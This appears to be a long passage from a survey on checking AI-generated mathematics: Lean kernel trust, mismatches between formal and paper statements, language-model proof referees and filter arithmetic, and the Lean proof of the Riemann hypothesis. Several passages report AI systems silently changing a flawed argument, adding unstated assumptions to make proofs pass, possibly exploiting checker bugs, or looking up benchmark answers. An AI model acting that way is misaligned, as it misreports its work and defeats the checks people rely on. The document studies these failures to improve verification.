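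AI systems might search for bugs in Lean on their own if finding a bug were easier than finding a proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026) wrote in December that he had not yet seen an agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He works for the organization that develops Lean, so he is well placed to hear of such a case, though he would not have heard of an exploit that nobody noticed.

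The concern led him to build a checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability. His first version, begun in July, justified each step of every check in a simple form of set theory, but this was too slow. The later version, con-leche, needs only one general proof, which covers everything it will ever accept. Claude wrote the program and the proof under his close supervision. In November, people used con-leche to check Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

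According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026), the proof guarantees that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot contain a contradiction unless set theory does. This rules out programming mistakes like the one in July. Con-leche also loses no speed, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. The program that translates con-leche into machine code could still have bugs, so Breitner used AI to produce a second version, con-ron, in a different programming language. Such a bug is very unlikely to affect both versions. Since October, Lean has included these two checkers along with nanoda and lean4lean, and one command runs them all.

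Some trust is still necessary. The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so a bug in that kernel might have let a faulty proof through. Such a bug would matter only if con-leche also contained a mistake that the faulty proof concealed. The proof also assumes that set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

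Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, raises a different objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". By a skeptic's standard, he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. By that standard, mathematicians would also not know that most of the published theorems they rely on are true, because few mathematicians reread the proofs they cite. A formal proof at least lets a skeptic repeat the check without being an expert in the subject.

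Hardly anyone has the equipment to check the largest proofs, though. Buzzard could compile the Fermat proof only on a machine provided by the company whose work he was examining. De Moura reports that one Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines and that some proposed libraries would exceed a billion. External checking currently involves exporting the whole proof and checking it again, which does not scale to projects of this size. His team is working on more compact files and on checkers that examine only what has changed.

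## Whether the formal statement says what the paper says

A checker can confirm that a Lean file proves the theorem stated in it, but not that this theorem is the one in the paper. Someone has to read the formal statement and every definition it uses, and compare them with the paper's wording. If the two agree, the formalization has statement fidelity.

In his advice on Xena about AI-written Lean code, Kevin Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement matches the informal one, and only then whether the code compiles. A computer can compile the code, list its axioms and run it through several kernels, but comparing the statements takes a reader who knows both the mathematics and Lean.

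### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Buzzard's example is a two-line definition much like this one:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

An attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean might read: for all natural numbers n, a, b and c, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. This statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it, because a false statement can be well formed. The author has to correct it by adding the assumption that a, b and c are positive.

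Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover this mistake, since a false statement has no proof. Mistakes that make a statement too weak are more dangerous. If the author had added the missing assumption but typed `n = 3` instead of `n ≥ 3`, Lean would accept a correct proof of a single case that mathematicians have known since the eighteenth century.

A definition can also make a statement true for the wrong reason. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example that amounts to this. Let n be the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers, and let r = 1/(n + 1). No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution, so r has no meaning in the original text. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, `sInf`, returns 0 when the set is empty. In Lean, r is therefore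 1, and Lean accepts a proof that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

### How much there is to read

For Fermat's Last Theorem, the reader has only one line to check, because the natural numbers and their powers come from Mathlib, whose definitions human experts have reviewed. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was also easy to check, because Mathlib already contained it.

The Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, is much harder even to state. Buzzard describes a proposed Lean version submitted to Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures repository. In November 2026, this version needed more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib just to state the problem. Mathlib still lacks some of the concepts in the conjecture, such as the "cycle class map", so the contributors had to define them.

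Axiom Math's machine-checked classification of the finite simple groups has a long proof and a long list of definitions. Buzzard reports that the file with the final statement imports more than 900 files, totaling over 250,000 lines, from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library.

A reader who wants to know only what the theorem says can skip most of that. By Buzzard's count, about 5,600 lines contain the definitions its meaning depends on. At 100 lines an hour, reading them would take 56 hours, compared with 2,500 hours for everything the file imports. They include the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 simple groups that belong to none of the infinite families. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked these definitions carefully, and most of them are not yet in Mathlib.

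He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The theorem is that every finite simple group appears on a certain list. If a faulty definition had replaced a sporadic group with some other group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and Lean could not have accepted a proof. But this argument does not rule out a definition that is too broad. If one family on the list contained every simple group, the theorem would be trivially true, and only someone who reads the definitions can rule that out.

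### How often code and paper differ

Buzzard writes that 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release come with Lean code, and that in around 38 cases, or 13 percent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that the code did, and Buzzard suspects that the company published the release before some formalizations were complete. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, though Buzzard considers even that impressive. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer believes that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a problem in topology, also fails to state the main theorem.

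Other counts from the same release are hard to reconcile with these. Buzzard estimated that 45 percent of the 722 papers, or about 325, have some Lean code, while OpenAI said it had formalized the main results of 300. The figure of 290 is for theorems, and several papers can be about the same theorem. Readers can't tell from any of these totals whether the code for a particular paper covers its main result.

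The Lean proofs for the papers on Kaplansky's direct-finiteness conjecture cover the central construction but not everything the papers claim. The main paper constructs a group and, in an algebra built from it, two elements a and b for which ab = 1 but ba ≠ 1. By an earlier theorem, such a group cannot be "sofic", which roughly means that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate it. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the release, notes that the Lean statement leaves out this consequence. One companion paper has its own Lean proof and another has none.

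A more recent OpenAI result has a similar gap. In December 2026 the company released six papers on exotic four-dimensional spheres, which have the same topology as the ordinary sphere but a different smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the Lean proof establishes that one such sphere exists, while the papers claim infinitely many. One is enough to disprove the smooth Poincaré conjecture, so the Lean proof covers the disproof but not the claim of infinitely many.

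The group at Meta that formalized textbooks in the spring had much more serious problems. It announced 45,000 verified declarations from 26 books. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who compared parts of the code with the books. Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which the group claimed to have formalized 56 percent of the target statements, and could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the algebraic geometry folder contained proofs of exactly those results that Mathlib already had. Meta's group had checked fidelity mainly with other AI systems. The quoted comments come from critics and concern individual books, so they give no error rate for the whole collection. But they show that the number of declarations Lean accepts is a poor measure of how much of a textbook someone has formalized.

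AI systems may also add an assumption that makes the proof easier. GPT-5.6 Sol formalized *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) for its author over eight days in summer 2026. On the second day, the formalization exposed gaps in his arguments that several AI reviews had missed, and the model repaired them. But when he compared the finished code with his manuscript, he noticed that two branches of the main theorem still relied on assumptions that did not follow from those in the paper. Further work removed these assumptions by the next day.

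An added assumption can also point to a fault in the paper. *Paper2Lean* (2026) discusses a 2003 theorem about a method that approaches a solution step by step. The published proof uses "by hypothesis" that the steps shrink to zero, but the theorem does not list this hypothesis. The Lean version adds the hypothesis, so it matches the proof better than the printed theorem does, but it does not show that the theorem holds as printed.

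In another case, a typographical error had weakened a condition. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) reports that the published version of a theorem in quantum computing required k ≥ md, but a later step in the proof needed k ≥ 400md. The Lean version uses the stronger condition. A literal translation would have preserved the mistake, so a difference between the code and the paper can come from an error in the paper.

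### What Lean proved about Navier–Stokes

The most prominent dispute about fidelity concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow can "blow up", with some quantity becoming infinite in finite time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that on September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. About ten thousand AI agents produced the proof in 88 hours, and formalizing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

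OpenAI says its repository contains Lean formalizations of the results in its papers. Bastounis and colleagues compared the prose proof with the code and found intermediate results that differ.

One difference concerns the equation Nφ = F, where F is a given function, φ is the unknown, and N takes a derivative in a fixed direction. According to the prose proof, bounds on the first m + 4 derivatives of F are enough to control the first m derivatives of φ. The Lean proof needs bounds on the first m + 5.

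The prose argument breaks F into waves, each with a frequency k. Bounds on m + 4 derivatives of F make the size of each wave shrink like (1 + |k|)^−(m+4). Solving the equation multiplies that size by at most a constant times 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by at most about |k|^m. The result shrinks like (1 + |k|)^−3, so the sum over all frequencies in two dimensions is finite. The Lean proof uses one more derivative and gets the exponent −4, which is also enough.

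The prose proof therefore claims more here than Lean has checked. If the paper's bound for solving the equation is right, the short calculation above supports that claim, so the mismatch doesn't suggest an error. The extra derivative in the Lean version also always exists, because F is infinitely differentiable.

In the other example, the prose and the Lean code prove different bounds on a term involving pressure, by different methods. The Lean bound contains a quantity that the prose bound does not, and neither bound follows easily from the other.

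Such differences are likely when an AI system has to revise its code until Lean accepts it, since that test doesn't reward following the original argument. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1. The model silently switched to the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Lean's acceptance confirmed that the theorem was true, but didn't reveal that the original proof was wrong.

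Their paper therefore shows that OpenAI's code does not follow its prose, not that the theorem is unproved. They say they make no claim about whether the prose proof is correct, and write that the Lean code "merely tells us that the theorem is correct". They conclude that the prose still needs ordinary peer review. This matters to anyone who wants to learn from the argument or reuse one of its lemmas, because Lean may have checked a different lemma.

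A checking system for statistics papers already records this distinction. In one test described in *KAPPA* (2026), a lemma bounded a quantity ρ by the smaller of two numbers. The lemma was true, but its proof included the false claim that ρ was at most half the smaller number. For example, if the numbers are 1 and 3, ρ is 3/4, which is more than half of 1. The system labelled this a gap in the paper's argument and did not count the lemma as an error.

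Whether the final Navier–Stokes theorem in Lean matches the announced one is a separate and more important question. When Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote in September, independent mathematicians had not finished reviewing the 166-page paper, a review that included comparing the two statements. A commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) argued that a wrongly coded statement was more likely than a bug in Lean, but presumed that someone had checked the statement carefully by then. By October, Hales was listing "Navier-Stokes forced blowup" among formalized theorems.

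The word "forced" matters because most people mean the version without an outside force when they speak of the Navier–Stokes problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official prize problem includes both versions. In September the institute said the problem "has apparently been settled", and OpenAI said it would not claim the prize. Someone who read only the headline could therefore have overestimated the result, even if the Lean statement matched the paper perfectly.

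Bastounis and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that reliable translation is impossible in general. Suppose a text defines a number as the smallest n for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers. If no such n exists, the text has no meaning, so a faithful translator has to know whether one does. They prove that no program can determine this for every polynomial, even with a device that solves the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops).

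The proof concerns an infinite family of texts, so it does not show that any particular paper is impossible to translate. The complexity results that Dean and Naibo use to argue that mathematics is inherently difficult have the same limitation. Authors usually prove that the objects they define exist, and a translator that isn't sure can ask or decline. The Meta textbooks are better evidence of how badly current systems can translate.

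### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

Another OpenAI result led to a dispute in which both sides had Lean proofs. Mathematicians can construct a "group von Neumann algebra" from a group, which keeps some information about the group and may lose the rest. Alain Connes conjectured that for a certain class of infinite groups, the algebra determines the group completely. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced ten results, all with Lean proofs. One was a counterexample to this conjecture, consisting of infinitely many different groups in the class that all have the same algebra.

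In September theHigherGeometer shared the abstract of a paper on PhilArchive, a repository for philosophy papers. The abstract calls the disproof invalid and concludes that the conjecture "remains open." It says the paper traces the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's code, finds two independent failures and proves both in Lean without any `sorry`.

Unless the kernel has a bug, Lean cannot accept proofs of two theorems that contradict each other. So either OpenAI's formal theorem is not a counterexample to the conjecture, or the objections proved in Lean do not contradict it. Someone has to read the statements to find out which, because running more checkers cannot settle it.

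The conjecture is false whichever side is right about OpenAI's code. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, gives another counterexample, found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhou had assembled a preliminary manuscript by July 27, before OpenAI's announcement. Both constructions combine a commutative group D with a second group H that acts on D. The algebra depends only on how H moves the points of a probability space built from D, and different groups can produce the same motion and therefore the same algebra. OpenAI's basic example uses two versions of D, only one of which has elements of order four, whereas Zhou keeps D and H the same and changes how H acts on D.

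Zhou's paper confirms only part of what OpenAI claimed. It gives one pair of groups, whereas OpenAI's formal theorem gives an infinite family, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*. They examined 18 assessments of the ten August results and found no confirmed, substantive error in a main result that had survived scrutiny. Only one of those assessments, a favourable one, deals with the Connes result, so the evidence on it is thin.

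Sienicki and Sienicki recommend distinguishing the theorem in Lean, the theorem in the paper and the achievement in the announcement. Critics can also misread a statement, as happened in their own project. An early audit reported an error in OpenAI's proof about quantum parallel repetition, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, turning a probability of failure into a probability of success. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, and the auditors withdrew it after looking at the original.

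### Making statements easier to check

One remedy is to agree on the formal statement before anyone proves it. Experts can then examine it once, and an AI system cannot adjust it to suit a proof. Formal Conjectures collects such statements. Users can check that a proof is of the agreed statement with comparator, which is listed on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages. A reader then needs to study only the statement and its definitions, though for the Hodge conjecture these still take up more than 10,000 lines. Shared definitions need especially careful review because a mistake in one affects every theorem built on it.

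Authors can also disclose exactly what they have formalized. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) has a table that matches results in the paper to Lean theorems and shows whether each Lean version has the same form as the printed one. The accompanying text explains that one lemma was not formalized because the Lean proof does not need it, and that one formal definition requires a degree of at least 7 where the paper requires 5. This change does not affect the results, because every random graph in the paper has a larger degree. With such a table, a reader can find in minutes what Buzzard had to work out by comparing OpenAI's code with its papers.

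Software can help with the comparison. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that displays each assumption of a Lean theorem next to the phrase in the paper that it formalizes, and marks any assumption the paper doesn't state. One of its example papers has about 26,000 lines of Lean, but the author can confirm a theorem's assumptions one by one without reading the proofs. This would make it easy to notice extra assumptions like those in the equidistribution paper.

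An AI system could also translate the Lean code back into English, but Bastounis and colleagues object that someone would have to check this second translation too. The English version can still help a mathematician who does not read Lean notice an obvious mismatch, though a fluent translation may repeat the paper's statement and miss what the code leaves out.

Public archives can record how complete a formalization is. *Lean Pool* (2026), which describes an archive maintained by AI, lists the formalization of Zhou's counterexample as "conditional". In formal mathematics this usually means that the theorem assumes some of its ingredients without proof. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily miss this.

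Comparing the formal statement with the paper's is easiest for someone who already knows what the theorem is supposed to say. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how mathematicians can use AI to verify their own papers in Lean, with instructions for anyone who subscribes to a leading model. An author who does this can recognize a missing case or an unwanted assumption before the paper appears. A model produced OpenAI's October manuscripts, so for many of them the first person to compare the two statements will be a reader.

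## Language models as referees of informal proofs

About 420 of OpenAI's October manuscripts came without a Lean proof of their main result. Experts have time to read only some of them, but a language model can read them all. In the simplest setup, the model takes a problem and a proposed proof as input and labels the proof correct or incorrect. The label can be wrong, because a model can accept a false step that Lean's kernel would reject.

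A model may accept a wrong proof or reject a correct one. It can avoid the first mistake by rejecting every proof and the second by accepting every proof, so a useful test has to measure how often it makes each.

### Grades, objections and repeated reviews

For contest problems, researchers often give the model a rubric that assigns points to each part of the argument and ask it for a grade from 0 to 7. A correct proof may take a different approach from the official one, so *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) groups the known solutions by approach and uses a separate rubric for each group.

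A rubric requires a known solution, which a new theorem lacks. For research proofs, a model can instead list the errors it finds, quote the passage where each one occurs and explain what is wrong. An expert can then go straight to the passage and judge the objection. The explanation matters because a model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 888 AI-written proofs of university-level problems that experts had labelled. GPT-5.5 rejected 73 percent of the wrong proofs, but it rejected only 55 percent for reasons that matched the experts' analysis.

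A program can also ask several fresh instances of a model to review the same proof. Taking a majority vote is risky, because a single fatal error ruins a proof even if most reviewers miss it. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), which describes a harness for research problems, rejects a proof if any review identifies a concrete fatal defect. Kong and colleagues trained a model to check proofs and accepted a proof only if the model approved it in all eight reviews. On 94 proofs held out of training, this rule raised the share of wrong proofs rejected from 77 to 85 percent and lowered the share of correct proofs accepted from 81 to 79 percent.

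### Pseudo-formalization

Models tend to perform worse on long inputs, so a long proof is hard for them to check in one go. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, divide the proof into blocks that a model can check separately. The blocks are in ordinary language, but each has explicit premises and an explicit conclusion, as a formal proof would. The method has four steps:

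1. A model rewrites the proof as a series of blocks, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument that connects them. Each block names the other blocks it uses, and these references may not form a circle. The prompt forbids the model to repair mistakes along the way. A separate check compares every block with the original and sends back any that claims more, claims less or leaves something out.
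2. The model checks each block in a fresh session. It sees the block, the assumptions in force and the statements of any blocks that this one uses, which it takes as true. It has to decide whether the argument proves the conclusion and whether the conditions for using each cited block hold.
3. Another session, the calibrator, collects all the objections. It discards typos and other harmless points, according to how strict the user wants the check to be, and gives a verdict on the whole proof.
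4. The program repeats the process several times and accepts the proof only if every run does.

One of the paper's examples is a wrong solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solution shows that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma treats this as if it meant that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} has members of both signs but doesn't contain the negative of either. The checker had the earlier statement right next to the argument that misused it, and flagged the lemma.

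The translation in step 1 might remove the error that the checker is supposed to find, as when GPT-6 Astra turned a wrong proof about a polynomial into valid Lean. But in Barkallah and colleagues' experiments, comparing the blocks with the original helped only a little, and skipping the comparison saved about a quarter of the cost. The calibrator mattered much more. When the researchers took every objection to a block at face value, the method did worse than asking a model to judge the whole proof.

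### How many errors the models miss

To test the method on research proofs, Barkallah and colleagues built FirstProofGradingBench from the referee reports that Abouzaid and colleagues had collected on 39 AI solutions in June. They left out one of the four systems because its proofs contained so many errors. They kept only the remaining solutions that every referee thought needed major revisions or that every referee called essentially flawless. That left 13 flawed proofs, three correct ones and a list of 24 errors. A model got credit for finding an error only if it quoted the faulty passage and described the fault correctly.

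In a single run, GPT-5.5 found 66 percent of the errors with pseudo-formalization and 54 percent when it judged whole proofs directly, a difference of about three errors out of 24. Repeated runs raised the share found to 71 percent for pseudo-formalization and hardly changed it for direct judging. Nearly a quarter of the objections from each method matched nothing in the referees' reports. The test included only three correct proofs, too few to show how often either method would reject a correct one.

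The researchers also collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. Even after eight runs with a smaller model, both methods missed about 40 percent of the known errors. Both raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, though some of these may point to real errors.

Kong and colleagues' collection has enough correct proofs to measure both kinds of mistake. GPT-5.5 accepted 27 percent of the wrong proofs and rejected 21 percent of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 4 percent of the correct proofs but accepted 62 percent of the wrong ones. Nearly all of GPT-5.5's false rejections came from being too strict, such as treating a conventional omission as a gap. The researchers had selected proofs on which a checking model gave inconsistent verdicts, so both models would probably do better on ordinary ones. Being good at writing proofs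 did not make a model a good judge overall. GPT-5.5 was the best prover in the test, but it missed many reasoning errors of a kind it seldom made.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted mistakes that should each lose a certain number of points, producing 48 solutions to grade. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and large disagreements count much more than small ones. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. No model reached 0.70 with the experts, even when given the official solution and marking scheme. Without the solution and scheme, which is closer to the situation in research, the best model reached 0.53.

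The study measures partial credit, so it doesn't report how often models accepted wrong proofs or rejected correct ones. The average grades do suggest that some models overlooked planted errors. With the marking scheme and one standard prompt, the most common of Kimi K2.5's 16 grades was on average 2.2 points too high, Gemini 3 Pro's was 1.4 points too high, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's was 0.6 points too low.

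In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) design their test for a setting where experts read the proofs that the model passes. Because correct proofs of hard problems are rare, they first limit the share of correct proofs that a filter may reject, for example to 5 percent. They then try to reject as many wrong proofs as possible within that limit.

The OSVerify method relies on the idea that checking a specific objection is easier than finding one. A model searches for possible errors in the whole proof, then in each half and each quarter, always with the full text available. For each suspected error, the program then runs 16 checks of whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. If enough checks confirm any one error, the program rejects the proof.

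The researchers tested OSVerify on 94 solutions, 59 wrong and 35 correct, to the 20 problems from First Proof's first two rounds. It was allowed to reject at most 5 percent of the correct solutions, which here means one of the 35. Within that limit, OSVerify rejected 58 percent of the wrong solutions, while asking the same model 16 times about the whole proof caught only 36 percent. With extra training for the part that judges suspected errors, OSVerify caught 62 percent.

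These results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the rejection threshold using the same 94 solutions. In a separate test on contest problems, they set it in advance using 100 other correct proofs. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 wrong proofs and two of 50 correct ones. On the other hand, they used weak models, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 mini, to imitate problems too hard for the checking model.

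A model with web access may also look up the answers to a public benchmark. Barkallah and colleagues blocked First Proof's website and GitHub to prevent this. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), which used 21 proofs from First Proof, discarded and repeated any run whose log mentioned the project.

### A filter in front of the experts

Suppose an AI system produces 100 candidate proofs, of which 20 are correct, and an expert needs 20 hours to read each one. Reading them all takes 2,000 hours, or 100 hours for each correct proof. Suppose instead that a language model filters the candidates first, passing 90 percent of the correct proofs and 10 percent of the wrong ones. The experts then receive 18 correct proofs and eight wrong ones, and never see the other two correct proofs. Reading these 26 proofs takes 520 hours, or about 29 hours for each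 correct proof.

In general, let p be the share of candidates that are correct, a the share of correct proofs that the filter passes, and b the share of wrong proofs that it passes. For each correct proof they find, the experts read

> 1 + (1 − p)b / (pa)

proofs on average. With p = 0.2, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, this is 1.44 proofs, or 29 hours.

The filters researchers have measured are worse than this one. The table applies their rates to the same 100 candidates. The rates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 come from Kong and colleagues, and those for OSVerify come from Nie and colleagues' results on First Proof solutions.

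| Filter | Proofs to read | Wrong proofs among them | Hours per correct proof found | Correct proofs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| Illustrative filter | 26 | 8 | 29 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 21 | 47 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69 | 50 | 72 | 1 |
| OSVerify with training, 5 percent limit | 49 | 30 | 52 | 1 |

The two studies used different proofs, so the table isn't a ranking of the filters. But even the most lenient filter cuts the experts' time per correct proof by more than a quarter.

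Filters save the most time when correct proofs are rare. If only 6.5 percent of candidates are correct, as in DeepMind's earlier Erdős project, the illustrative filter reduces checking time from 308 hours per correct proof to 52. But more than 60 percent of the proofs that pass are still wrong.

### Why a second filter helps less

A second filter with the same pass rates helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the two filters' mistakes were unrelated, the second would pass only a tenth of the eight remaining wrong proofs, which is less than one. But one model has already missed the errors in those eight proofs, and a similar model is likely to miss them too. If both filters make exactly the same mistakes, the second passes the same 26 proofs.

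Let m be the share of wrong proofs that each filter passes, and let r be the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The share of wrong proofs that get through both filters is

> m² + r·m(1 − m).

For m = 0.1 this is 1 percent when r = 0 and 10 percent when r = 1. False rejections follow the same formula, so the example works out like this:

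| Correlation | Wrong proofs passed | Correct proofs passed | Hours per correct proof found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 16.2 | 21 |
| 0.39 | 3.6 | 16.9 | 24 |
| 1 | 8 | 18 | 29 |

The middle value comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. A panel of k judges with average correlation r is equivalent to about k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges, or 2.2 here. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/r, or 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a panel of ten was equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, and that choosing models from different families did not remove the shared errors.

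Neither of those papers tested proof checking, but Nie and colleagues saw a similar limit with proofs. When they raised the number of votes on each First Proof solution from 16 to 64, the share of wrong solutions rejected stayed at 36 percent. Repetition can reduce random mistakes, though. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, single grades from a small model correlated with human grades at 0.56, and averages of five grades correlated at 0.73. Adding grades from two Gemini models raised the correlation above 0.8, because their mistakes differed more from the small model's.

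Shared mistakes matter especially for proofs from a harness. The harness's own critic has already missed any errors left in such a proof, and a filter built on the same model will probably miss many of them too. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes such a system for economic theory, acknowledges that a flawed lemma would go undetected if the proposer and the verifier shared the mistake.

### Triage or final verdict

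The case for using models to decide what experts read first is already strong, because the models' objections are often right and people can check them. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts examined 29 errors that an AI judge had flagged in AI-written proofs and confirmed 26. The other three concerned a missing case that the human proof covered but the proposition did not require. Nie and colleagues report that OSVerify, running on stronger models, found a mistake in a number theory paper on the Manin constant that human readers and 12 rounds of AI review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed.

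OSVerify also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it, and experts confirmed them. The mistakes were worth finding, but the main conclusions survived after revision, so a judge that rejected every paper containing a mistake would have wrongly rejected all 11. A final judge also has to decide which mistakes are fatal, and strictness alone does not help with that. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), which reports on the Ramanujan Machine's July contest, describes a grading procedure that reduced false acceptances of prose proofs by a factor of up to 2.5. The procedure also rejected more correct proofs, so its overall agreement with human graders was no better.

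Supporters of models as final judges can fairly reply that human referees miss errors too, and that journals could never have people check every line of every paper. Most of the error rates above also come from models that are no longer the best available. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, accepts that mathematicians should change their practice if reliable evidence shows that a system makes fewer mistakes than people on a particular task. For now, he gives a promising argument to two or three other models, uses their objections to save time, and then reads the argument critically himself. He does not count the models' agreement as independent confirmation.

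His caution is justified even for the illustrative filter, which is better than any of the measured filters in the table. Eight of the 26 proofs it passes are wrong. If experts read all 26, they spend 160 hours on those eight. If the filter's verdict were final, nearly a third of the accepted theorems would lack a valid proof, and other mathematicians might build on them. Letting a model make the final decision makes more sense where mistakes do little harm, for example when a harness chooses which lemma to try next.

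Triage can discard correct proofs without anyone noticing, because nobody reads the rejected ones. In the example, two of the 74 rejected proofs are correct. An expert who spent 200 hours reading ten of the 74, chosen at random, would have only a 25 percent chance of finding at least one of the two. Running the filter on proofs already known to be correct and counting how many it rejects, as Nie and colleagues did with their 100 contest proofs, takes much less time. Idrissi points out that a system may perform differently after an update or on a different subject, so its users would have to repeat the test each time.

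## Understanding a proof already known to be correct

Levent Alpöge released his 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, with only a four-page note that does not contain the proof. According to Fukui, Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around the argument, and that posting an enormous, unreadable document would be inappropriate. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared the Lean and Mathlib communities' "full confidence" in the proof. A few days after that, Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

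The note put the length of a written version at more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge later admitted that this figure was a joke. The real length is about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

### What mathematicians can explain so far

The overall plan of the proof is already fairly clear. Naskręcki (2026), in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, lays it out in an illustrated online atlas. The plan relies on a link between the zeros of the zeta function and the prime numbers. A zero with real part β makes certain weighted sums over the primes up to x stray from their expected values by about x^β. The proof uses this link in three steps:

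1. For arbitrarily large numbers Y, a certain weighted sum over the primes stays below x^(1/2 + 9ε) for every x from Y to Y^(3/2). Here ε is a positive number that can be as small as one likes.
2. A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would push the sum above this limit somewhere in such a range, so no such zero exists.
3. The zeros lie symmetrically on either side of the line where the real part is 1/2. A zero to the left of the line would have a partner to the right, so every zero lies on the line.

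The second and third steps use methods that number theorists know well, but the first is difficult. To get the bound, the proof uses a chain of about √x theta lifts, or about 1,000 when x = 1,000,000. A theta lift is a standard construction that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting the chain's length.

The day after the release, the number theorist Michael Rubinstein had a 164-page guide to the proof, and a day later he had expanded it to 265 pages. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he wrote the guide with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, a bound like the one in step 1, and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. On December 2, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave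 a short derivation that also leaves out the proof of the crucial arithmetic bound. So mathematicians can explain why such a bound would imply the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody has yet written out for human readers why the bound is true.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a new version of the formal proof that is about 76,000 lines long, less than a hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein confirmed that it proves exactly the same five theorems. But Fukui quotes the team's warning that "No mathematician has read it through."

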